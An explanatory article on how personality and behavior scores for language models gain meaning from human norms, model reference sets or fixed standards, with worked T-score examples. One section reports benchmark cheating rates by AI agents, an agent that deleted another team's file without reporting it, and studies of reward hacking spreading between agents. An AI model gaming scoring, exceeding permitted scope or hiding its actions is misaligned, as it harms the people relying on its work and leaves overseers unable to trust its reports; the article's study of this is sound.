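# Scoring AI personality against other language models: the reference group of current models

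## How a trait score gets its meaning from a comparison group

A personality score for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a number that places the model on a trait such as agreeableness, openness or caution. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) define personality as an entity's characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behavior, and call it "synthetic" when the entity is a model. Researchers borrowed many of their trait tests from human psychology, where a score usually gets its meaning from a comparison with other people's scores. A model's score can also be compared with human scores, a fixed requirement or the scores of other language models. Comparing models with each other requires a reference group, which is a pool of current models whose scores show what is usual.

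### Models and instruments

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training turns the base model into a tuned model, which acts as an assistant and follows instructions. Models that share a developer, a base model or a training recipe form a model family. Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models from four families: PaLM, Llama 2, GPT, and Mistral and Mixtral, which share a developer. They found stronger evidence that a personality test measured something dependable in the larger models and in the tuned ones.

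A self-report instrument is a questionnaire in which the respondent rates statements about itself. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the questionnaires that researchers have given to models. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements covering openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The respondent rates each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the score for a trait is the average rating of its statements. The 60-item version of the HEXACO questionnaire has ten statements for each of six traits, including honesty-humility. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements covering Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

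A tester first has to decide what counts as a model's answer. Serapio-García and colleagues put one statement and its rating options into a prompt, computed the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation, and ranked the options to get the rating, instead of letting the model write freely. They entered each statement separately so that it could not influence the answer to another. They also repeated the tests 1,250 times per model with different surrounding text, because a model's output can change a good deal with the wording of the prompt. Part of that text was one of 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes"), which the prompt told the model to match. A model's trait score therefore depends on the prompting procedure, and two models' scores are comparable only if the tester used the same procedure for both.

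Questionnaires are open to response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the statement. The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* gives the examples of habitually agreeing and preferring the socially desirable option. If every statement on a questionnaire describes cautious conduct, a model that agrees with nearly everything will get a high caution score.

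A behavioral measure records what a model does in tasks or conversations. To measure caution, a tester might write 200 tasks in which a model has permission to tidy a folder, and count how often it asks before permanently deleting a file. This gives a percentage, whereas the questionnaire gave an average rating, and the two may not agree. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that consistent answers on an agreeableness questionnaire may not reflect a tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks.

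### From a raw score to norms

Larch, an invented model, rates the twenty statements in an invented caution questionnaire. Its ratings add up to 78, so its average is 78/20 = 3.9 out of 5. This average is a raw score, meaning a score that has not yet been compared with others.

A caution score of 3.9 is above 3, the middle of the rating scale, but that midpoint has no known connection with a moderate amount of caution. The average score also depends on how strongly the statements are worded. Almost any assistant might agree with "I check my work", and far fewer with "I refuse to act while any doubt remains", so the person who writes the questionnaire can raise or lower the average without any change in the models. School tests have the same problem. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, compared two items from the Stanford Reading Test that served the same narrow teaching objective,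 recognizing the spelling "ir". In the norm population of second-graders, 56% marked "firm" correctly and 88% marked "girl" correctly. A raw score on a reading test at least gives the share of items a child got right. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) points out that personality measures rarely have right answers, since they measure typical behavior, whereas ability tests measure best performance.

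The raw score lacks norms, which are the average, spread or percentiles of a reference group's scores. A reference group involves two easily confused lists of models. The target population, which NCME calls the "reference population", is every model the group should represent, for instance all tuned models available to the public this year. The reference set is the models actually tested, whose scores supply the norms. If the reference set is a poor sample of the target population, the norms can mislead even when they are calculated correctly.

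Two formulas turn a raw score x into a position relative to the reference set:

z = (x − mean) / SD

T = 50 + 10z

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean. The z-score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The T-score is the same distance on a scale with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, which removes most of the minus signs and decimals. A third statistic, the percentile rank, uses only the order of the scores. NCME defines it as the percentage of scores below a given score. The teaching notes *Norms and Standardized Scores* also count half of the scores equal to it:

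percentile rank = 100 × (number below + half the number equal) / number of scores

Suppose the reference set is ten invented models with caution scores of 3.6, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.6, and Larch is the model that scores 3.9. The mean is 4.10. The squared distances from the mean add to 0.78. Dividing by nine (one less than the number of models, as is usual when a sample stands for a larger population) and taking the square root gives an SD of 0.294. For Larch, z = (3.9 − 4.1)/0.294 = −0.68 and T = 50 − 6.8 = 43.2. Two models score lower and only Larch scores 3.9, so its percentile rank is 100 × 2.5/10 = 25.

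| Raw score | z-score | T-score | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | −1.70 | 33.0 | 5 |
| 3.8 | −1.02 | 39.8 | 15 |
| 3.9 (Larch) | −0.68 | 43.2 | 25 |
| 4.0 | −0.34 | 46.6 | 35 |
| 4.1 (two models) | 0.00 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 4.2 | 0.34 | 53.4 | 65 |
| 4.3 | 0.68 | 56.8 | 75 |
| 4.4 | 1.02 | 60.2 | 85 |
| 4.6 | 1.70 | 67.0 | 95 |

So Larch, which looked fairly cautious at 3.9 out of 5, is below average among these models. Its standardized score also depends on how spread out the other models' scores are. If their SD had been only 0.1 around the same mean, being 0.2 below the mean would have put Larch at z = −2 and T = 30.

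Unlike z- and T-scores, percentile ranks don't rise in equal steps with raw scores. A raw difference of 0.2 is worth 25 percentile points between 3.9 and 4.1, where models crowd together, but only 10 points between 4.4 and 4.6. *Norms and Standardized Scores* warns against averaging percentile ranks for this reason. With only ten models, the ranks are also coarse and depend noticeably on the definition used. Counting only the scores strictly below Larch's gives it a rank of 20 instead of 25. The z- and T-scores also depend on how they are calculated. If the tester leaves Larch out of the norms and compares it with the other nine models, its T-score falls from 43.2 to 42.7. These choices don't change the overall interpretation of Larch's result, but a published score should come with the rule that produced it.

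Test makers often build the comparison into the number they report, as with a T-score. *Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (Tong, 2025) describes how they add normative information during scaling, the step that converts raw scores into reported ones, so that users can compare a test-taker with a relevant reference group. Ranking test-takers against each other is about as old as mental testing. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) quotes Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, whose intelligence test appeared in France in 1905. They conceded that their scale could not measure intelligence the way one measures a length, but said it could show whether one person stood above another, or above the average of people considered normal. They thought that for practical purposes this was as good as a measurement.

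### Three readings of one score

Larch's 3.9 can also be compared with human scores or a fixed cutoff. Suppose a sample of adults has answered the same twenty statements, with a mean of 3.4 and an SD of 0.6. Larch's z-score against these human norms is (3.9 − 3.4)/0.6 = 0.83, and its T-score is 58.3. By self-report, Larch is more cautious than the average adult but less cautious than the average model. If a company uses only models that score at least 3.5, Larch passes regardless of how the adults or the other models scored.

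The three results are consistent because the raw score stays the same and only the comparison changes. But someone who writes "Larch is cautious" could mean any of the three results, or could be contradicting one of them, and readers can't tell which unless they know what Larch is being compared with. People disagree about which comparison suits which purpose.

Testing specialists call a score norm-referenced when they compare it with the scores of a group, whether of people or models, and criterion-referenced when they compare it with a fixed standard. In the Institute of Medicine's example, a college applicant learns that she is at the 60th percentile, while a learner driver learns only whether he passed, not how he compares with other drivers.

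The distinction comes from Robert Glaser of the University of Pittsburgh. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainee bomber crews with the usual methods, which were chiefly meant to compare trainees with one another. ASCD's *Criterion Referenced Measurement* recounts that he later asked whether such methods still made sense where instruction had truly succeeded. He first used the term "criterion-referenced" in a 1962 book chapter with David Klaus, and he answered his question in *American Psychologist* the following year. Glaser described achievement as a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, with particular behaviors marking each point. A criterion-referenced score places a student on that continuum and so describes what the student can and cannot do, in Glaser's words "independent of reference to the performance of others".

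A criterion in this sense is a whole scale of behavior, but many later writers took it to mean a pass mark. Glass traces this change through Robert Mager, who in 1962 told teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance for every objective, and W. James Popham and T. R. Husek, who in 1969 defined a criterion as a "performance standard". By 1976, four of the five papers at a symposium on criterion-referenced testing dealt with cut-off scores. Glass regards this as a misreading of Glaser, who mentioned minimum levels only once in the 1963 paper. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, finds the ambiguity in Glaser's paper itself, which refers to both "an absolute standard of quality" and specified behaviors. NCME's current definition covers both uses.

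The two senses differ in Larch's case. The company's threshold of 3.5 is a cut score, a point on the scale at which the treatment of a model changes. The 3.9 would be criterion-referenced in Glaser's original sense only if it came with a description, such as how often models at that level ask before they delete a file. A behavioral measure comes closer to providing such a description because its raw score already counts what a model did. A maximum acceptable rate of cheating on tasks is a fixed standard of this kind. Traits also fit Glaser's continuum less neatly than school subjects do, because arithmetic has a perfect performance at the top, while more caution is not always better. Whoever sets a standard for caution therefore also has to say how much is wanted.

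### What the testing standards require of a norm group

For human tests in the United States, the main authority on these matters is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of the country's educational research, psychological and measurement associations. Two provisions of the 2014 edition deal directly with norm groups. Standard 5.8 says that norms should refer to clearly described populations, and that these should include the people or groups with whom users will ordinarily want to compare their own test-takers. Standard 5.9 covers the report of a norming study, which should specify

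- the population sampled, and how the sampling went
- participation rates and any weighting of the sample
- the dates of testing
- descriptive statistics, and how precise the norms themselves are.

*Norms and Standardized Scores* summarizes the requirements for a norm group as recency, representativeness and relevance. To meet them, a description of a pool of models would at least have to give the exact versions, the test dates, the prompting procedure and the larger population of models that the pool is meant to represent.

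The Institute of Medicine adds that every member of the intended population should have an equal chance of being sampled, and that larger samples generally come closer to the population's distribution. It also warns that scores can be inaccurate and misread when the norm group excludes the kind of test-taker being scored. This would apply to a base model scored against norms from tuned assistants. Changing the procedure can cause the same problems. An examiner who gives extra guidance can make a test-taker look better than the norms warrant, and a tester who rewrites the prompt for one model runs a similar risk.

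NCME uses the term "user norms" for statistics from a group that represents no well-defined population, such as everyone who happened to take a test during a certain period. A table of whichever models a laboratory had at hand provides user norms. Larch's percentile rank of 25 would then hold among the ten models in the table, but there would be no basis for extending it to language models in general. Local norms deliberately describe a limited group that matters to one user, such as the six models a hospital is allowed to buy, and are not meant to represent a larger population.

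Under Standard 5.21, anyone who proposes a fixed standard, or cut score, should record the reasons for it and the procedure that produced it. Under Standard 5.23, data on how test performance relates to the relevant criterion should inform the cut score where feasible. The company that demands 3.5 from Larch would need some evidence about how models scoring above and below 3.5 behave.

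## Should models be compared with people, with each other, or with a fixed standard?

The usual argument for taking norms from other models has three premises:

1. A norm group should resemble the test-taker.
2. Models' scores on personality tests have a different distribution from people's.
3. Human norms therefore place most models near one end of the scale, where it is hard to tell them apart.

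Each of the three premises is partly true. Even if they were entirely true, they would show only that models make a better reference group than people, not that a reference group is more useful than a fixed standard.

### Does a norm group have to resemble the test-taker?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to giving models human personality tests because of a "population mismatch". Test makers select and check the statements in a questionnaire using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, that does not include language models. They compare this to giving young children the SAT, a US college admissions test for older adolescents. The children would get scores, but these would not have their usual meaning.

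Human norms clearly fit GPT poorly in the research for *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), which included the MMPI-2, a clinical questionnaire with norms based on people. The test-taker had to be either male or female, so the researchers entered GPT as male because it had chosen that answer three times out of five on another questionnaire. They also gave it a birth date in 2001.

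The US testing standards do not quite require resemblance, though, because Standard 5.8 ties the choice of group to the comparison that users want to make, which may well be with people. It makes sense to compare a child's height with adults' heights, because a tape measure works the same way on both. A questionnaire similarly needs measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of a trait should have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. One reason to doubt that human questionnaires meet this requirement when models answer them is that *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found mismatches between models' test scores and their behavior.

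But comparing models with each other doesn't guarantee invariance either. Sühr and colleagues point out that developers train models to different degrees on different data, so the same test may measure different things in two models. Researchers also haven't settled whether a model is one individual or a population of characters that different prompts bring out. A z-score treats the model as an individual, whether the norms come from people or from models. The premise about resemblance is therefore a problem for both kinds of norms, though probably a bigger one for human norms.

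### How models score beside people

Early models looked fairly ordinary when compared with people. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, gave a 50-statement Big Five questionnaire to BERT and GPT-2, neither of which was trained as an assistant. They put a blank in each statement and recorded which of five words, from "never" to "always", was most likely to fill it. This gave a score from 0 to 40 for each trait, which they converted to a percentile using survey data from about 1,015,000 people. All ten scores were within 26 percentile points of the human median. Caron and Srivastava took this as a sign that the models had picked up the population's distribution of personality from their training text.

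Sühr and colleagues suggest that even a crude answering habit could produce human-looking scores like these, because human averages often lie near the middle of the rating scale (between 2.89 and 3.66 out of 5 in one reference sample). Under Caron and Srivastava's scoring rules, a program that answered "sometimes" to every statement would score 20 on every trait, which is almost exactly the human average they give for extraversion and emotional stability.

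| Trait | BERT, percentile | GPT-2, percentile | Human mean (SD) | z-score for "sometimes" throughout | Highest possible z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 42 | 54 | 19.60 (9.10) | 0.04 | 2.24 |
| Agreeableness | 39 | 25 | 27.74 (7.29) | −1.06 | 1.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 54 | 73 | 23.66 (7.37) | −0.50 | 2.22 |
| Emotional stability | 60 | 71 | 19.33 (8.59) | 0.08 | 2.41 |
| Openness | 24 | 39 | 28.99 (6.30) | −1.43 | 1.75 |

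Caron and Srivastava warn that some of the five answer words may be more common in the training text than others, which could bias the absolute scores. Percentiles near 50 are therefore weak evidence that BERT and GPT-2 had ordinary human personalities.

Tuned models give more lopsided answers. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave five questionnaires to five GPT and Llama models. On the IPIP-NEO, the models averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5 for agreeableness and between 1.8 and 2.5 for neuroticism. But the pattern depends on the questionnaire. On the Big Five Inventory, the same models scored between 3.0 and 3.4 for neuroticism, at or above the midpoint.

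The most thorough comparison with people is more recent. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, five times in English and five times in Chinese. For the Big Five part, they started from a public dataset of 1,015,341 records, apparently the one Caron and Srivastava had used. They kept only records that were the sole submission from an internet address and had valid answers to all 50 statements, which left 603,322 people. They averaged each model's scores over the ten sittings and converted the average to a z-score against these people.

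The models overlapped most with people on extraversion. On agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness (which the questionnaire calls "intellect or imagination"), the models generally scored higher than people, and their scores were closer together. The largest standardized differences were in conscientiousness and emotional stability, though the size of these differences varied by model. Shao and colleagues use these results to describe where models fall in the human distribution, and do not assume that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both groups.

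Unanswered items make the results harder to interpret. The prompt allowed a model to answer "N/A" if a statement had no stable equivalent for an AI, and the researchers asked up to five times before recording an item as unanswered. Models still left 27% of the emotional-stability items and 22% of the conscientiousness items unanswered, and these were the two traits with the largest differences. Each trait score averaged only the items a model had answered, while the people in the comparison had answered every item.

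The evidence suggests that tuned assistants' scores are distributed differently from people's on most of the Big Five traits. It is weakest for extraversion and doesn't extend to BERT and GPT-2. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) abandoned human norms altogether because the difference was so large.

### Do human norms crowd models together?

Two invented assistants score 34 and 36 out of 40 for agreeableness on the questionnaire in the table. Against the human norms, their z-scores are 0.86 and 1.13, and their T-scores are 58.6 and 61.3. Against a hypothetical reference set of models with a mean of 35 and an SD of 1, their z-scores would be −1 and 1, and their T-scores 40 and 60. If both distributions were normal, the assistants would be at about the 80th and 87th percentiles among people, but at the 16th and 84th among models.

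Human norms put models' scores close together, but for z- and T-scores this is only a difference in units. Subtracting a different mean and dividing by a different SD can't change the order of the models or the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Anyone who has the whole pool's T-scores based on human norms can calculate the model-based ones from them.

Model norms also can't fix crowding caused by the questionnaire itself. No person or model can score more than 1.68 SDs above the human mean for agreeableness, because the scale ends there. If five models give the most agreeable answer to every statement, no reference group will separate them. Spreading the scores out also magnifies accidental differences along with real ones. The gap of 20 T-score points between the two assistants could come from one of them rating two of the ten statements one step higher.

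If nearly every assistant describes itself as more agreeable than most people describe themselves, a user may want to know that. Model norms would hide it by setting the average assistant's score to 50.

### The case for human norms

The main reason to compare models with people is that users are likely to do so themselves. Shao and colleagues observe that users meet models as conversational partners with persistent styles, and that these styles can affect how much users trust a model and whether they take its advice. Most users have far more experience of other people than of other models, so someone who reads that an assistant is "unusually agreeable" is likely to think it is more agreeable than most people. The description would mislead them if it meant that the assistant was slightly more agreeable than other available assistants.

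Human norms are also stable and based on large samples. With 603,322 respondents, the likely sampling error in the human mean is about 1/777 of an SD, compared with a third of an SD for a mean based on nine unrelated models. If the two human-norm studies did use the same dataset, a researcher could place GPT-2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one scale, even though the studies appeared in 2022 and 2026.

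However, a large dataset is not necessarily representative. This one consists of whoever submitted answers online, so it provides only user norms. Its mean is a very precise estimate for the people in the dataset but may be biased for people in general.

A more serious problem with the appeal to users' experience is that users experience what a model does, whereas these studies compare how models and people describe themselves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people rated samples of the models' responses. The models' self-reports barely tracked these ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 across five traits. Users' experience is therefore a reason to use human norms for behavioral measures, such as ratings of a model's conversations alongside a human adviser's, but a much weaker reason to use them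 for self-report questionnaires.

### Rank and level

The main objection to model norms is that a model's rank among other models doesn't show whether its conduct is acceptable. This objection matters most for traits that can cause harm, such as a tendency to cheat.

In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Researchers gave each model ordinary tasks to carry out as an agent in 25 scenarios, recorded the share of runs in which it cheated, and averaged the shares. Cheating means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report.

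The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Press coverage mostly reported the results as a comparison. For example, the headline of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes the two companies' newest models as "far less likely to cheat".

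A buyer who hears only that a model ranks in the middle of 20 for cheating learns that about half of the others cheat less often. This is useful because it shows that better options exist, but the buyer still wouldn't know whether to expect eight spoiled jobs in a thousand or several hundred.

Now imagine a second pool in which every model cheats exactly a tenth as often. The published rates are ten times higher than the rates in this imagined pool, yet every model has the same rank in both. The z-scores are the same too, because the factor of ten cancels:

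(x/10 − mean/10) / (SD/10) = (x − mean) / SD

T-scores and percentile ranks don't change either, but a fixed standard does separate the two pools. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 jobs a month, similar to Gray Swan's tasks, and has enough staff to find and fix 20 bad ones. It can then accept a cheating rate of up to 2%. The table applies this limit to seven of the models. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

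| Model | Published rate | Within 2%? | Imagined rate | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | yes | 0.08% | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | yes | 0.11% | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | no | 0.41% | yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | no | 0.80% | yes |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | no | 1.86% | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | no | 5.09% | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | no | 6.28% | no |

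A tenfold difference in the level of a whole pool is plausible. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of cheating on cybersecurity tasks, one of which found it in 0.3% of all logs and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. A reader who saw only a ranking could not have noticed such a change.

A good rank in one pool also doesn't mean the same as a good rank in another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the institute's rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, which range from 7.8% to 14.1%. Claude Mythos Preview ranked best in that pool, at 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon has almost the same rate in Gray Swan's pool, where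 it can rank no higher than eighth. Being the best of the models tested therefore reveals little about how well a model behaves in absolute terms, though the tasks were different, so the similar rates don't show that the two models are equally honest.

The same objection applies to human norms. If people cut corners in a tenth of such tasks, a model that did so slightly less often would look good by comparison but might still be unacceptable to the company with 20 repairs to spare.

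### Problems with fixed standards

Anyone who sets a fixed standard has to justify the number. Gray Swan's overview labels the cheating measure "lower is better" but gives no acceptable rate. The 2% limit above came from one company's capacity for repairs. A company whose agents make payments might find even 0.1% too high, while one whose agents draft internal notes might accept 5%.

A reference set can help in choosing a fixed limit. In Gray Swan's results, one model meets a limit of 1%, so that limit is achievable, but a limit of 0.5% would currently exclude every model in the pool. Other models' scores show how much choice a strict limit would leave, though they can't determine what is safe.

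The other difficulty is that a model's score depends on the test as well as the model. A mean cheating rate of 8.0% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the rest, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. The rate also depends on how cheating is detected and how the model is prompted. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cases. When Kouremetis gave models increasingly strict warnings against cheating, the overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

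A model's behavior also depends heavily on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that meets a 2% limit on its own could exceed it many times over in a team, so the limit has to specify the setting.

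When the test changes, models' ranks may change less than their scores. Sühr and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of how researchers interpret benchmarks, cite image recognition studies that rebuilt well-known test sets from scratch. The models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. They add that the order is stable only when the models share training data, which competing companies' models generally don't. This is some reason to trust a ranking more than the exact rates behind it, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs to know the rate.

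### Traits without a right amount

Defenders of model norms can reply that cheating is an unusually easy case for a fixed standard, because everyone agrees that less is better. Many traits have no right amount. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about behavior typical of language models and gave each one 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers yielded five traits, including boldness (original, confident and opinionated responses) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help). Boldness has no passing score, so a model's score can only be compared with other scores.

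Contreras therefore also reports z-scores within the pool of 25, which let readers compare measures that use different units. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-report for guardedness was slightly below the pool's average (z = −0.32), while the human ratings of its responses were far above it (z = 1.92). Readers can see this disagreement without a fixed standard for guardedness.

The reply is right about questionnaire scores, whose units are arbitrary, but it would be wrong to conclude that no fixed standard can exist for such traits. A particular use often provides one. A company whose assistant reads its answers aloud over the phone might set a maximum of 60 words, and could count the words without testing any other model. By contrast, there is no right amount of verbosity for a general-purpose assistant, because one user wants a sentence and another wants an essay. Even then, the length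 of its answers could be compared with how much people write, for example how much a human expert would write in answer to the same question.

Comparing models with each other also can't make up for a poor measure. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings, the highest of the five traits, but with only 25 models the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.70. For boldness the correlation was 0.10, so a model's rank on the questionnaire is a poor guide to how bold people will find it. A buyer who wants a bolder model would be better served by ranks based on people's ratings of the models' responses.

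### Which question each yardstick answers

A school choosing between an AI tutor and a human one needs to know how the AI's patience or bluntness compares with a person's, so human norms are the relevant ones, preferably from ratings of real lessons. Once the school has settled on an AI and is choosing between products, it needs to know how they differ from one another. Human norms are of little use for this if all the products score far above the average person, but norms from current models make the differences easy to see.

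The school needs a fixed limit to decide whether a product is fit to work unsupervised with children, because neither comparison can settle that. The limit could be, say, on how often the tutor marks wrong answers as correct, and the school needs some evidence about what happens to pupils whose tutors are above and below it. It should apply the limit before it looks at the ranks, because one product will come first even if all of them are over the limit.

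## How a pool of models becomes a scale

Researchers have built model-based scales from a clinical questionnaire meant for people, from a questionnaire about chatbot behavior, and from records of AI agents at work. In all three cases they standardized the scores with the mean and standard deviation of a pool of models. In the last two, the pool also determined which traits were scored, because the researchers looked for traits in the ways its models differed.

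### A clinical questionnaire answered in character

A person taking the full MMPI-2 marks 567 statements true or false. For their MindShift benchmark, Vasiliuk and colleagues kept fifteen scales for content such as anxiety, depression and cynicism, and three validity scales, which help detect implausible or defensive answers.

Each prompt starts with a short first-person description, such as one of a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising design. It then gives one statement from the questionnaire and stops where "true" or "false" should follow. The researchers took 100 of these personas from an existing dataset, and every model answered as each of them. They then repeated the test with an extra psychological description, which they call a bias. Each of the fifteen content scales has three biases, one pointing away from the trait, one mildly toward it and one strongly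 toward it. With 45 biases and 100 personas, each model produced 4,500 more sets of scores.

MindShift uses the ordinary T-score, 50 + 10 × (x − μ)/σ, separately for each scale. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ come from language models. Vasiliuk and colleagues interpret the result in bands:

| T-score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| above 70 | high |
| 56–70 | increased |
| 45–55 | average |
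| 30–44 | decreased |
| below 30 | low |

They add that extreme scores usually indicate pathological traits and poorer adaptation. That interpretation comes from using the test with people. The norms now come from models, but nobody has shown that a model with a T-score of 72 for depression behaves in a disordered way.

The outer bands also rarely apply. The published results without biases include 450 scores, covering 25 models on eighteen scales. Only one falls outside the range from 30 to 70, the tuned version of Mixtral's 28 for health concerns.

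Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated μ and σ from answers with and without biases, so a T-score of 50 doesn't describe the average model's ordinary character. If they used everything they collected, 4,500 of each model's 4,600 sets of scores (98%) came from a persona with an added psychological description. Two of the three descriptions for each scale push its score up. Some probably affect other scales too, such as the one meant to produce low anxiety, which describes a rude, self-centered person with a cynical view of the world. Even without biases, the models answered as the vegetarian swimmer and 99 other invented people, never as themselves.

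The published scores show the effect on the scale. Without biases, the 25 models average about 47 for anxiety and 46 for depression. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scores 51 for depression, which is in the "average" band, but 21 of the other 24 models score lower. The 25 depression scores have a standard deviation of 6.4 points rather than 10, because σ also includes the differences between personas and between biases.

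The makeup of the reference set is in some doubt. Vasiliuk and colleagues state that the norms rest on 41 models and 135,000 answers. An "answer" must be a whole set of scores, because single true-or-false replies would run to many millions. But 41 models with 4,600 sets each would give 188,600, and leaving out the sets without biases would still give 184,500. The stated total exactly matches 30 models with biases alone (30 × 4,500). The published tables cover 25 models without biases and 29 with them. Readers therefore can't reconstruct the norms or say with confidence which models a score of 50 refers to.

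The validity scales are meant to detect response bias like that of the tuned version of Falcon 7B, which answered "true" 96% of the time. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded the model from their validity analysis for this reason, but it still appears in the table of results, with scores between 57 and 64 on thirteen of the fifteen content scales. Vasiliuk and colleagues suggest that training as an assistant may have amplified some of its traits, but its tendency to answer "true" is a simpler explanation. If its answers also went into the norms, they will have shifted the mean used to score the other models.

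Tuning had the opposite effect in most of the other pairs. It lowered the depression score from 63 to 45 for Gemma 2 9B and from 58 to 44 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Vasiliuk and colleagues also found that related models had similar scores, and that base and tuned versions formed separate clusters.

Models answered multiple-choice questions worded in four tones, from polite to rude, as a test of whether their scores were related to other behavior. Models with higher defensiveness scores wrote longer answers (rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81 on two question sets). Models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often between tones on one set (a correlation of 0.78), while answers to the other set stayed consistent. The correlations are large, but their p-values imply that only about eleven models took part. With eighteen scales to choose from, a few strong correlations could easily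 arise by chance.

MindShift's main results compare each model with itself, measuring how far its scores move when the researchers add a bias, so they don't need a reference group. The shifts on the fifteen content scales add up to 5.56 for the tuned Mixtral, the most responsive model, and 0.80 for the base version of Llama 2 7B, the least responsive. A second measure, the share of comparisons in which the score moved the right way (for instance, a strong bias produced a higher score than a weak one), ranges from 55% for the tuned Falcon to 91% for several models. These figures describe how well a model plays a part, and the T-scores describe its answers while playing one, so neither provides norms for how it usually behaves as an assistant.

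### Traits derived from models' answers

Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbots' behavior. In 240 of them, a model rates from 1 to 5 how well a statement describes its typical behavior. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. A model answered each item 30 times, always in a fresh conversation, and its score on the item was the average of those answers.

The next step was a factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose scores rise and fall together. If models that report adding many disclaimers also report long preambles, a single underlying factor may account for both. Contreras analyzed the 240 rated statements, settled on five factors, and kept the 100 statements that were clearly related to one factor and only weakly related to the others. Contreras found mostly the same factors when repeating the analysis, leaving out a different developer's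 models each time.

A model's raw score on a factor is the average of its ratings for the factor's statements, with the ratings reversed for statements that count against the trait. Contreras converted each raw score to a z-score within the pool of 25 models.

| Trait | Statements | Lowest raw score | Highest raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 29 | 1.49, Gemma 3 27B | 3.79, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
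| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | 26 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| Guardedness (cautious, declines unclear requests) | 16 | 2.77, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.67, Gemini 3.1 Flash |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 10 | 2.12, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.44, MiMo V2 Pro |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 19 | 1.81, GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.35, Gemma 3 27B |

The raw scores contain information that disappears in the z-scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest z-score for deference, 1.61, but no model's raw score reaches 2, so even the most deferential model in the pool rejects a deferential description of itself. Guardedness is the reverse case. Sonnet's raw score of 2.77 corresponds to z = −2.54 and Gemini Flash's 4.67 to z = 1.49, which is enough to recover the scale:

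SD = (4.67 − 2.77) / (1.49 + 2.54) = 0.47

mean = 4.67 − 1.49 × 0.47 = 3.97

Llama 4 Maverick's z-score of −0.32 therefore corresponds to a raw score of about 3.8. Its self-rated guardedness is lower than the average model's but still on the "agree" side of the scale.

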